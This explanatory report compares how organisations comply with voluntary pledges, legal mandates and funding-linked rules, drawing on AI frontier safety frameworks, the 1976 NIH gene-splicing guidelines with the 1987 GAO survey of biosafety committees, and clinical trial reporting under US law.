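# Compliance with voluntary and mandatory AI safety standards, and the effects of liability and funding

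## Voluntary, mandatory and funding-linked safety standards

A safety standard is a written rule, legally binding or not, on how to do risky work safely. Biologists who handle dangerous microbes work under such standards, as do operators of nuclear sites and companies that run drug trials. Since 2023, governments and companies have written many for artificial intelligence. An organisation may follow a standard because it promised to, because a statute requires it, or because a funder made it a condition of a grant. Lawyers treat these cases very differently, but whether organisations behave differently in them is a difficult empirical question.

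### Three kinds of obligation

A voluntary pledge is a public promise to follow a standard, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In the best-known AI example, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. They promised, for instance, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledge covers only the companies that signed it, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor what they did. The consequences of breaking the pledge therefore depend on how a company's customers, staff and critics react. The US federal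 government still largely prefers voluntary safeguards, as Tam describes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and bills in Congress that would require audits and incident reports have yet to become law.

A legal mandate is a standard that a statute or regulation requires, with legal penalties for breaking it. One example is California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the Attorney General can sue over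 a breach, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. In the European Union, the European Commission checks compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

A funding-linked mandate applies to an organisation only because it accepts public money, and the penalty for non-compliance is the loss of that money. EU research grants include such a mandate for AI. The EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) requires AI systems in funded projects to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, even if the project only uses a system someone else built. According to the guidance page *Artificial intelligence*, grant holders must comply with the ethics provisions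 of the grant agreement, but the Commission only "strongly encourages" them to use its checklist for trustworthy AI.

The funder checks compliance with funding-linked standards. Under the standard terms for research grants in general from UKRI, the British public research funder, a breach may lead UKRI to suspend, terminate or recover a grant. Where applicable, it lifts the sanction once the recipient supplies satisfactory evidence of compliance. The research organisation is responsible for everyone on the project, including third parties. In the United States, the National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* describes new grant certifications, on discrimination rather than safety, that the government treats as material to payment under the False Claims Act. That statute lets the government sue those who obtain its money by false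 claims, so a university in breach could be sued as well as lose its grant.

The same rule can fall into different categories for different organisations. A rule that a funder attaches to its grants is a funding-linked mandate for a publicly funded laboratory, meaning a university, government or non-profit laboratory funded mainly by public grants or contracts, but it is at most a voluntary standard for a company that takes no grants. The two kinds of organisation can therefore be compared under one set of rules.

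### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Most of the AI evidence concerns frontier AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their main safety standard is the safety framework, which a developer writes for itself and publishes. It states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) sets out what a good frontier safety framework should contain. The developer should identify the risks, decide how much risk it will accept, name its protective measures in advance and say who makes the decisions. The core of the framework is an if-then rule. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the framework should name the protections against theft and misuse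 that must be in place and commit the developer to pause if it can't provide them. Twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so at the time of the paper's assessment.

These frameworks began as voluntary pledges but are no longer voluntary in California, where SB 53 makes a large developer liable to the $1 million penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. The developer still writes the framework and may weaken it, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for the steps that matter most, wording that is hard to violate.

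### What counts as compliance

Studies of compliance count at least three different things. The easiest to count is formal registration or signature, such as signing a pledge, joining a body or filing a form. The second is public evidence, meaning documents that show outsiders that the organisation did what it promised. The third is actual conduct, which usually takes an inspector, an auditor or an insider to establish. Here, a compliance rate is the share of required or promised actions for which there is evidence that the organisation did them.

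Apple's compliance with the White House commitments depends heavily on how it is measured. Apple signed them in July 2024, so it complied fully from then on if signing is the measure. Wang and colleagues instead broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for company documents published up to the end of that year. Apple met four of the indicators (13.3%). How Apple actually behaved is unknown, because a zero on an indicator means only that the search found no sufficient public document. Apple had also had only five months to publish such documents, while the other companies had had at least 15. Companies also have legitimate reasons not to publish some information, such as how they protect their model weights from theft.

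The gap also appears within a single promise. All 16 signatories got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, 12.5% of the group, could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. A study would therefore report full compliance with the promise to share information if it counted memberships, but very little if it looked for sharing with government.

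Public documents can also make an organisation look more compliant than it is. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found 1,394 model cards (the pages that describe a model) that refer to the EU's AI Act. In 1,128 of them the reference was a short statement, typically about who is responsible for compliance rather than how to achieve it. Developers can also fail to follow a framework that is clear. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to. Establishing that allegation would take the kind of inquiry that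 voluntary pledges seldom provide for.

### Who signs

Even a perfect measure of conduct would not eliminate selection bias, because those who sign a pledge may be those who would have done what it asks anyway.

Comparing compliance rates can make a voluntary pledge look more effective than a law, even when the law changes more companies' behavior. Suppose ten companies build AI models, and five of them already test for dangerous capabilities. A government invites all ten to sign a testing pledge, and only those five sign. Compliance among signatories is 100%, and the pledge has changed nothing. If the government instead requires all ten to test by law, and eight do, compliance is only 80%, but three more companies test than before.

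The AI record shows signs of this. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%. The two-month difference can't explain much of that gap, since both groups had over 15 months to produce evidence before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, but they had no record of what the companies did before signing, which they would need to test this properly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise describes the Seoul commitments as pledges by self-selected participants, and observes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally. Such revisions can also raise the compliance rate, by bringing a company's promises into line with its conduct.

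Selection is only a partial explanation. The six companies that signed at Seoul but published no framework were evidently not already doing what they had promised. A pledge that is easy to sign attracts some organisations that mainly want the credit.

### A rule for when organisations comply

A simple rule helps in sorting out the reasons. An organisation complies when

c < p·S + q·D + r

On the left, c is the cost of complying, in staff, equipment and delay. The terms on the right are what the organisation avoids or gains by complying. The chance that someone finds and punishes a breach is p, and S is the penalty, whether a fine or a lost grant. Not complying raises the chance of a harm the organisation must pay for by q, and D is the damages it would then owe. The last term, r, is the gain in reputation or market access. The rule is a simplification for comparing cases, not a calculation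 that real organisations should be expected to carry out.

Consider a firm that is free to ignore a certain standard. Complying would cost it $200,000 a year. Ignoring the standard would add 0.1%, one chance in a thousand, to the yearly risk of an accident for which it would owe $500 million. No regulator can fine it, so p·S is zero, and suppose that its customers neither know nor care, so r is zero as well. The expected damages are

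q·D = 0.001 × $500,000,000 = $500,000

That is two and a half times the cost of complying, so the firm follows the standard out of self-interest. It would keep doing so unless the added risk fell below 0.04%, or one in 2,500. This calculation assumes that the firm could pay $500 million.

A university laboratory might have to follow the same standard, at the same cost, as a condition of a $2 million grant. The laboratory estimates a 5% chance that the funder will discover a breach and withdraw the money, so p·S is $100,000. If it expects no lawsuits and no reputational benefit, the right-hand side is only half the cost, and the laboratory does not comply. It therefore breaks a standard it is required to follow, while the organisation in the earlier example complies voluntarily. The figures are invented but plausible.

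Ignoring the rule's other terms, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation outweighs a $200,000 cost only if the developer puts the chance of punishment above 20%. A developer just over the state's revenue line takes in about $1.4 million a day, so one maximum fine is less than a day's revenue. The European figure of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for the same company. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a new office that will lead enforcement of the state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General has also encouraged AI workers to report wrongdoing. Both steps should raise p, the chance of punishment. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would raise S, the penalty, to as much as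 $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

Staff and money affect the rule mainly through c. A company with a safety department and a modern building needs to buy less than a laboratory with neither. The inequality also applies only if the organisation can find the $200,000, and a laboratory might have good reason to comply but no budget for it.

The rule leaves out other influences on compliance, including professional norms, ignorance and habit. *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023), which draws on interviews with experts on laboratory safety, lists a sense of responsibility and the spread of norms through international training among the motives for following voluntary standards, alongside market access. *Studying AI Act Mentions* found a few model owners who argued, partly because they misread the law, that the AI Act did not apply to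 them, and people who think they are exempt do not estimate p. A laboratory may also keep up a precaution out of habit for years after anyone remembers the reason for it. Finally, the rule treats an organisation as a single decision-maker, but in a university the administration may stand to lose the grant while a researcher decides at the bench whether to follow the procedure.

The inequality does not guarantee that a legal duty outweighs a promise, because a large D or a large r can have more effect than a small p·S. Organisations could therefore, in principle, comply better with a voluntary standard than with a mandatory one. Hadshar thinks, with 60% confidence, that this may sometimes happen, and gives the American rules of 1976 on recombinant DNA as an example. The question is whether it does happen after accounting for selection and the choice of measure, and, where it does, how much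 of the difference comes from the threat of lawsuits and fines and how much from having the staff and money to comply.

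## Gene-splicing rules of 1976: funded universities and unfunded companies

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes in this DNA copies it whenever it divides, and may produce the protein that the new gene codes for. Drug companies later made human insulin this way, but in the early 1970s nobody knew whether some of the new bacteria would make people ill.

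In 1972 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA back into *E. coli*, but the biologist Robert Pollack objected that such bacteria might escape and colonise people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and shelved the experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) recounts that a much easier way of joining DNA appeared in 1973, and that in July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked scientists to hold off from certain experiments until they had assessed the risks. This moratorium had no legal force, but Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the scientists involved, later wrote that everyone observed it, including those who thought it misguided.

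The moratorium ended in February 1975 at an international conference in Asilomar, California. The scientists there agreed that the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, based its June 1976 guidelines on these recommendations.

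The guidelines matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. Part of the containment was physical, such as the design of the laboratory and its equipment. Part was biological, meaning strains of *E. coli* that scientists had crippled so that they would die outside the laboratory. (The Harvard geneticist George Church later found that some of these strains could survive after all, by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*.)

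Because the guidelines were not a regulation, NIH could enforce them only through its contracts with the institutions it funded. It made compliance a condition of funding, requiring those institutions to sign a memorandum promising to comply, and could withdraw their money if they didn't. David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, recalled that NIH supplied more than 90% of the money for this research, so the threat was a large one. Two big private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, adopted the same rules. A company that took no money from any of these funders could legally ignore the guidelines, which made them a voluntary standard for most of industry.

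NIH left daily oversight to local biosafety committees. Each institution set up its own committee, with at least two members from outside, registered it with NIH and sent in the members' names. The committee reviewed proposed experiments, checked that the containment was right and monitored the laboratories. Companies could also register a committee, which was the closest option they had to a voluntary pledge.

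### Where the claim about industry comes from

Hadshar suggested in a 2023 report that companies followed these guidelines better than universities did. She spent about 40 hours on the report, which she wrote for Holden Karnofsky, who was collecting case studies of standards in other fields to inform work on AI standards. She worded the claim cautiously and gave it 60% confidence, meaning a 60% chance that she would still believe it after another 40 hours of work. Her reasons were that Berg believed it and that companies probably had more resources than universities and were more worried about liability.

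She relies for Berg's view on an interview he gave to Grace, who makes the claim much more strongly. Grace writes that companies were never required to follow the guidelines but "they apparently always did", and that they did so more rigorously than most academic organisations. Grace's notes cite two interviews from 2015, in which Berg told her that industry conformed more than almost any academic centre, and Baltimore that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA.

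The chain contains no other evidence. Neither man gave a number or described an inspection. They were recalling events from almost forty years earlier, and both had a stake in them, because Asilomar is famous as a model of scientific self-government partly because of the idea that even people NIH couldn't punish went along with it. They may still be right, and Berg did know the industry, since his department ran a programme to teach company scientists the new technique.

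But his reason for running that programme weakens his point. He told Grace that for the first five or even ten years, most corporate laboratories had nobody who knew how to do this kind of work. Industry's early record may look clean partly because universities were doing nearly all the experiments, which left companies few chances to break the rules.

Berg's explanation of why companies followed the guidelines also differs a little from Hadshar's. He said that their plants and laboratories stood in the middle of communities, and he speculated that neighbours would have picketed a company and closed it down if they had learned that it was dodging the guidelines. It was cheaper for companies to build the most secure facility anyone could think of. Universities had less money and could afford only simple changes to their existing laboratories. Baltimore likewise mentioned the threat of bad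 publicity. In the previous section's inequality, these explanations concern reputation (r) and the ability to pay for compliance (c), and hardly involve damages in court (D). Hadshar's summary mentions liability, and it's a sensible guess that companies feared lawsuits, but Berg's recollection doesn't establish that they did.

### The survey of 1987

Much better evidence exists, but neither report uses it for this claim. In 1987 a House committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative arm (now the Government Accountability Office), how well the biosafety committees were working. For *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), GAO sent a questionnaire that May to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH. Of these committees, 248 belonged to public-sector institutions that had to comply and 64 to companies that mostly complied by choice. The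 chairs of 205 public and 56 private committees answered, 84% of the total. GAO also reviewed the committees' membership records at NIH and interviewed federal officials.

Both groups generally followed the guidelines, and the companies did so more closely. The guidelines required emergency plans for laboratory accidents, which 73% of the private committees and 41% of the public ones had adopted. The gap was as large for measures the guidelines left to each institution's discretion. Two thirds of the companies monitored the health of staff who worked with recombinant DNA, compared with 30% of the public institutions. Half of the companies and a fifth of the public institutions had containment rules stricter than NIH's.

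The private committees also seem to have been more active. A quarter of the public committees had not met in the previous two years to discuss recombinant DNA, compared with 9% of the private ones. The scientist whose work was under review usually attended meetings at 71% of companies, compared with 20% of public institutions. Private committees were more likely to have reported a violation to someone in authority within their organisation in the previous two years (24% against 10%), which could mean either that companies had more violations or that they noticed more. Only 4% of each group had reported a violation to NIH.

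These findings support Berg's impression, though public institutions did as well or better on a few points. Almost everyone provided safety training. Committees at public institutions were the only ones that announced their meetings to the public, and just 9% of them did.

These findings come from what the chairs said about their own committees, under a promise of confidentiality. They also cover committee procedures rather than laboratory practice. A committee can adopt an emergency plan and meet regularly while a scientist uses the wrong safety cabinet. Among the chairs themselves, 35% of the public ones and 26% of the private ones thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing their approval was going on without their knowledge.

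GAO tested that worry for universities, but nobody ran the same test on companies. An earlier study had identified 25 universities where, in 1984, at least one researcher was thinking of releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment within five years. In the new questionnaire, the chairs at 16 of the 25 said that their committees had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. Some of the researchers may have dropped their plans, but it looks as if many chairs didn't know what their colleagues were planning.

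The survey and Berg's comments also concern different periods. Berg was talking about the years when the rules were strict and fear of gene-splicing was new. By 1987 NIH had relaxed the guidelines so far that only about 16% of the research they had originally covered still needed a committee's approval before it began. The survey therefore measures how organisations followed light rules for a technique that most scientists no longer feared.

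### The companies that never registered

The survey's biggest problem is its sample. GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee with NIH, so the comparison is between nearly the whole public sector and the more willing half of industry. Voluntary pledges raise the same selection problem.

In the worst case, where none of the unregistered half of companies took a given precaution, the rate for industry as a whole would be half the rate among registered companies. The last column below gives the share of unregistered companies that would have had to take the precaution for industry as a whole to match the public sector.

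| Precaution | Public committees | Registered companies | All companies, worst case | Unregistered companies needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rules stricter than NIH's | 20% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Health monitoring of staff | 30% | 66% | 33% | 0% |
| Emergency plans | 41% | 73% | 37% | 9% |
| Laboratory inspections | 61% | 82% | 41% | 40% |
| Minutes of all meetings (committees that met) | 89% | 98% | 49% | 80% |
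| Safety training | 92% | 98% | 49% | 86% |

The result is more favourable to industry than one might expect. Companies did better than universities on the two discretionary measures at the top, even if every unregistered company did nothing. They also did better on emergency plans if just a small share of the unregistered companies had one. The survey can't show which group did better on the routine measures at the bottom, because industry as a whole could have been well ahead of the universities or far behind them. These figures treat "about half" as exactly half, ignore the few universities that had failed to register, and assume that the chairs told the truth.

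The worst case is surely too harsh. A company might have trained its staff and inspected its laboratories without telling NIH, and it might have stayed away for reasons unrelated to safety. A registered committee had to include outsiders. Among the private chairs who had accepted this arrangement, 24% agreed that community members threatened the security of proprietary information, compared with 4% of the public chairs. Companies that worried more about their secrets than these did would have been the most likely not to register.

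Grace's statement that companies apparently always complied is incorrect as stated. The guidelines called for companies to register a committee, and about half had not done so eleven years after the guidelines came out. The unregistered companies may have skipped only this paperwork and kept to the containment rules, but nobody has produced evidence that they did. Baltimore's statement that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation has the same problem.

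### Companies that were not free

The claim also assumes that the companies were free to ignore the guidelines, and some were not. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT, banned the research for three months and then for three more. It set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. In 1977 the council let the work resume under an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding within the city, regardless of who funded the research. Other towns passed similar rules. Biotechnology companies in these places faced a legal mandate and local inspectors.

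In the survey, 18 of the 56 private chairs (32%) told GAO that their company was required to comply. The published results don't separate them from the rest, so about a third of the "voluntary" group in every comparison is companies that considered themselves bound. Twenty-two public chairs, 11% of those who answered, made the opposite mistake. They believed that their institution was following the guidelines voluntarily, although its NIH funding made compliance mandatory. A funder's penalty can't deter much if the people in charge of compliance don't know about it.

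Local law probably doesn't explain all of the companies' lead, however. About 41 of the 56 companies had emergency plans. Even if all 18 bound companies had one, so did about 23 of the other 38 (61%), which is well above the 41% in the public sector. On the same assumption, the unbound companies were also ahead on health monitoring (50% against 30%) and, by a smaller margin, on stricter containment rules (26% against 20%).

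Companies that were not bound by the guidelines were also under pressure to follow them. For some years after 1976, Congress considered a statute on recombinant DNA, and one senator called for banning the research outright. Hadshar notes that both supporters and critics saw the NIH guidelines as a way to prevent legislation. Companies had the most to lose from a ban. Berg thought the prospect of a profitable industry finally led Congress to drop the idea. While legislation was still a threat, a company that flouted the guidelines would have given its opponents an argument for it. This reason to comply disappears once the threat has passed.

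### Money, staff or fear of lawsuits

If the better companies did take more precautions, the survey suggests some reasons why they may have done so. Companies were more likely to have a professional health and safety department. Such a department provided the biosafety training in 45% of the companies and 17% of the public institutions; in most of the others, the scientists running the projects did it. In 9% of the public institutions nobody was responsible for inspecting the laboratories, and in 10% nobody was responsible for drawing up emergency plans, compared with zero and 2% of the companies.

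Health monitoring is a good example of what such a department changes. Of the 36 companies that described their monitoring, 81% said it was a general programme that covered other staff too, so it isn't good evidence that companies took recombinant DNA especially seriously. A university without a general programme would have had to create one, which would have cost much more than adding gene splicers to an existing programme.

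Differences in the work may explain part of the gap. Fifty-six percent of the companies grew engineered organisms in volumes above ten litres, compared with 13% of the public institutions, and an emergency plan makes more sense for a large vat than for a flask. Companies also had fewer projects to oversee, with only 6% of private committees having reviewed more than 25 proposals in the past year, compared with 17% of public ones.

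The best evidence on liability comes from Asilomar itself. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, wrote to Berg asking to speak at the conference and was given a place on the last evening. He explained that scientists and their institutions could be sued for damages if the research harmed someone, and that workplace safety fell under the Department of Labor, whose inspectors could arrive unannounced and impose fines. Lawyers would have found most of this routine, but Dworkin recalled that the scientists found it "novel, shocking and frightening". Berg said that some of them blanched, and that the session changed the outcome of the meeting. People who had been inclined to carry on without rules decided they couldn't go home without recommending some. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who was there, found the reaction depressing, because his colleagues seemed more troubled by the lawsuits than by the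 thought of giving somebody cancer.

So the threat of damages can influence scientists. But the scientists Dworkin frightened were mostly from universities, though a few companies, including the insulin maker Eli Lilly, had also sent people. If fear of lawsuits worked so well on academics, it can't by itself explain why they later complied worse than companies did. Perhaps the fear wore off faster in universities, or professors expected their university to pay any damages, but we can't tell which from the record of the conference. Dworkin's talk also influenced the writing of the rules, which took one night of alarm, while following them took years of tedious effort.

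Moreover, by 1987 recombinant DNA research had turned out to be fairly safe, and GAO reported that many scientists thought it less hazardous than ordinary work with chemicals or infectious diseases. When harm is less likely, expected damages are lower, even for a rich defendant. Yet the gap between companies and universities was plain in 1987, so fear of lawsuits over engineered bacteria was probably not the main reason for it by then. The permanent safety departments seem a more likely explanation.

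If Berg and Singer are right, university scientists all obeyed the purely voluntary moratorium of 1974, even though it hurt their own careers. The field was small and its leading figures had signed the call for the moratorium, so anyone who broke it would have been found out on publishing. Academics evidently didn't object to safety rules as such, but they complied less well once the rule became permanent and required forms, meetings and building work.

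### Breaches in universities

The guidelines were less than a year old when a funded university broke them. Early in 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other groups to clone the rat gene for insulin. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium, which NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The public learned of the breach only that September, when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. The danger was probably slight, since NIH certified the original plasmid within months, but the case suggests that scientists saw waiting for approval as a risk of losing the race.

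This case is weak evidence of how universities compared with industry. An unfunded company that used the same plasmid in the same month would have broken no obligation. It would have had nothing to report to NIH, and Wade would have had no story. Lists of known violations will always make organisations bound by a rule look worse than those that aren't.

GAO describes a second university case, from Montana State. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a plant scientist there, asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about an experiment on Dutch elm disease. The agency told him he needed its approval first, but he put genetically engineered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus without it. The university's biosafety committee was not asked to review the project until nearly a month after it started. Strobel told newspapers he had committed "civil disobedience" because a review would have upset his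 field-testing schedule. He later said he had acted in haste and was wrong.

The university's committee concluded that the bacteria probably contained no recombinant DNA, in which case the NIH guidelines did not apply and the rule that Strobel broke was the EPA's. The investigators also learned that Montana State had hosted recombinant DNA research for several years before it officially set up a biosafety committee in December 1986, a decade after NIH made such committees a condition of its funding. The committee's chairman and an administrator blamed the delay on lethargy. The university's president reprimanded Strobel, and the EPA told him that future applications would need a co-sponsor and prior review by the committee. An EPA official admitted that these sanctions were mild but said that nothing else could be done.

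Inactive committees were still a problem in the 2000s. In 2004 and 2005 the Sunshine Project, a small Texan group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked biosafety committees around the United States for the minutes of their meetings, which the guidelines require institutions to provide on request. It reported that many university committees rarely or never met, had no proper minutes to send, or approved projects with little sign of discussion. The group was looking for failures, and missing minutes don't prove that a laboratory was unsafe. Some committees had few projects to review, and others worked by post or telephone, as many had told GAO they did. Still, the finding is consistent with the earlier survey, in which a quarter of the public committees had not met for two years. It doesn't show whether companies without public funding did better or worse, because they had no duty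 to send their minutes to anyone. Understaffing and the funder's reluctance to punish research it was paying for probably both contributed to the university committees' inactivity.

### The draft policy of 2026

NIH is trying to replace the guidelines. It published a draft biosafety policy on 19 August 2026, which is open for public comment until 19 October, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The current guidelines remain in force, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

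The main change is in what the rules cover. A comparison of the two texts by NIH (2026) shows that the current guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and similar molecules. The draft would cover biomedical laboratory research on natural microbes that cause human disease, on most genetically modified organisms, and on toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), wherever there is a known or potential risk to human health. At present, a scientist can work with a dangerous natural virus without coming under the guidelines, provided nobody has altered its genes.

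According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply the draft policy to all the research of this kind that it conducts or sponsors, including projects that somebody else pays for. The policy would bind a company with a single NIH grant as fully as it binds a university. The penalties would still be limited to funding. NIH could attach special conditions to an award, terminate it, or count a breach against the institution in later funding decisions.

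Instead of registering a committee and updating its membership each year, an institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for up to four years, before starting any of this research. It would have to report serious incidents to NIH within 24 hours, or as soon as it became aware of them. To encourage candour, the draft would also let institutions send confidential reports of near-misses to a new national centre, and NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment.

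The draft would leave compliance voluntary for organisations that take no NIH money, as it was in 1976. It says that they "are encouraged to follow the Policy principles", and NIH is asking the public how to get them to do so. Funded institutions already have to post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025 on a public website, and the draft would require them to post their incident reports too. Anyone could then repeat the Sunshine Project's exercise without writing letters, but only for institutions that NIH funds.

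## Reporting clinical trial results: companies, universities and a funder's rule

Clinical trials, which test treatments on people, allow a fairer comparison of companies and universities than the gene-splicing rules did. American law requires both to post the results of certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website run by NIH's National Library of Medicine. The website shows who is responsible for each trial, when it ended and when the results arrived, so anyone can count the breaches. This count doesn't depend on organisations volunteering, unlike the 1987 survey, which left out unregistered biotechnology companies.

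Unreported trial results can harm patients. *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, which The Good Men Project reprinted from the magazine Undark, reports that SmithKline Beecham (now GlaxoSmithKline) concealed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts.

### The statute and the funder's rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 applies to trials of drugs, devices and biological products that the FDA, the American drug regulator, oversees. It exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early tests. The sponsor, the organisation that starts and controls the trial, must submit the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*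 (2026) explains that this duty applies whether or not the FDA ever approves the product. However, a sponsor can get a certificate of delay for a product or use that is still unapproved.

For ten years people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. The government settled most of this with a regulation, known as the Final Rule, that took effect in 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) reports that the rule also let the FDA fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for each trial, a maximum that had risen with inflation to $12,103 by 2019.

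NIH introduced its own policy in the same year. It covers every trial that NIH funds, including the phase 1 trials and trials of diet or behaviour that the Act leaves out. Applicants must submit a plan for reporting their results, and the plan becomes a term of the grant if they win it. The Act also has a funding condition, which *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) describes. Before an agency releases more money to a grantee whose trial falls under the Act, it must check that the required results have been submitted. If they haven't, it must give the grantee 30 days to submit them.

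A university with NIH grants therefore risks losing its funding as well as being fined, while a company without grants risks only the fine. If formal penalties mattered most, these universities should report better than companies do.

### Reporting rates by type of sponsor

Early compliance was very poor. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were probably subject to the Act. Industry had funded about two thirds of them. Of all the trials, only 13.4% had results on the website within a year of ending, and 38.3% had them at any point in the five-year study period.

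A simple count of missing results from those years would be unfair to companies, because the law did not require results from many of their trials. Anderson and colleagues estimated from a sample that this was true of 45% of the industry trials, compared with 6% of the trials that NIH funded.

The Final Rule made it much easier to tell which trials had results due. In September 2019 DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole register of 316,342 trials and identified 4,209 whose results were due under the new rule. They left out trials with a certificate of delay and trials whose status was unclear. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4%, although there were only 194 of them.

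Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-government sponsors. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of on-time reporting were 3.08 times as high for companies (95% confidence interval 2.52 to 3.77), after adjusting for trial phase, location, the number of trials the sponsor had registered and several other factors. If 30% of comparable university trials were reported on time, an odds ratio of 3.08 would put companies at about 57%, which is less than twice the share.

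The companies' lead was smaller for reporting at any time, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Companies were more likely than other sponsors to meet the deadline, but less likely to report a trial once it was overdue. Measuring only punctuality would therefore make universities look worse than measuring whether the public ever got the results.

The European Commission requires sponsors to post results on a separate register within 12 months. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) covered 7,274 trials. Sponsors had reported results for about half of them, and companies and sponsors with many trials were again more likely to report.

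More recent American studies have found similar results. *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, which George Tidmarsh wrote as director of the FDA's drug centre, summarises two of them. One, which he co-authored and published in January 2025, found that reporting improved after 2017, particularly for trials with NIH funding. The other found that large companies generally reported better than academic medical centres (university hospitals and medical schools). NIH's policy may have caused the improvement, but the Final Rule took effect in the same year, so it is difficult to separate their effects.

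*Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* (2026) provides a newer count by type of sponsor. Companies had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 119 of their 247 completed trials in the country (48%), and other sponsors had done so for 26 of 686 (4%). The study did not separate trials that had to report under American law from those that didn't, and many of the Saudi institutions probably broke no rule.

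Companies don't lead in every comparison. Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, describes a study in which publicly funded trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov more often than industry trials, while industry trials had results more often in PubMed, an index of journal articles. That study also included trials that the law doesn't cover, so it is weak evidence about compliance.

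### Reporting without a legal duty

Trials of one class of diabetes drugs allow a rough comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* includes 811 trials that had passed their primary completion date. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that fell under the Act (89%) and for 177 of the other 687 (26%). The Act may have caused some of this difference even without fines, but it covers later-phase trials with a link to the United States, and sponsors of such trials may be more inclined to report anyway.

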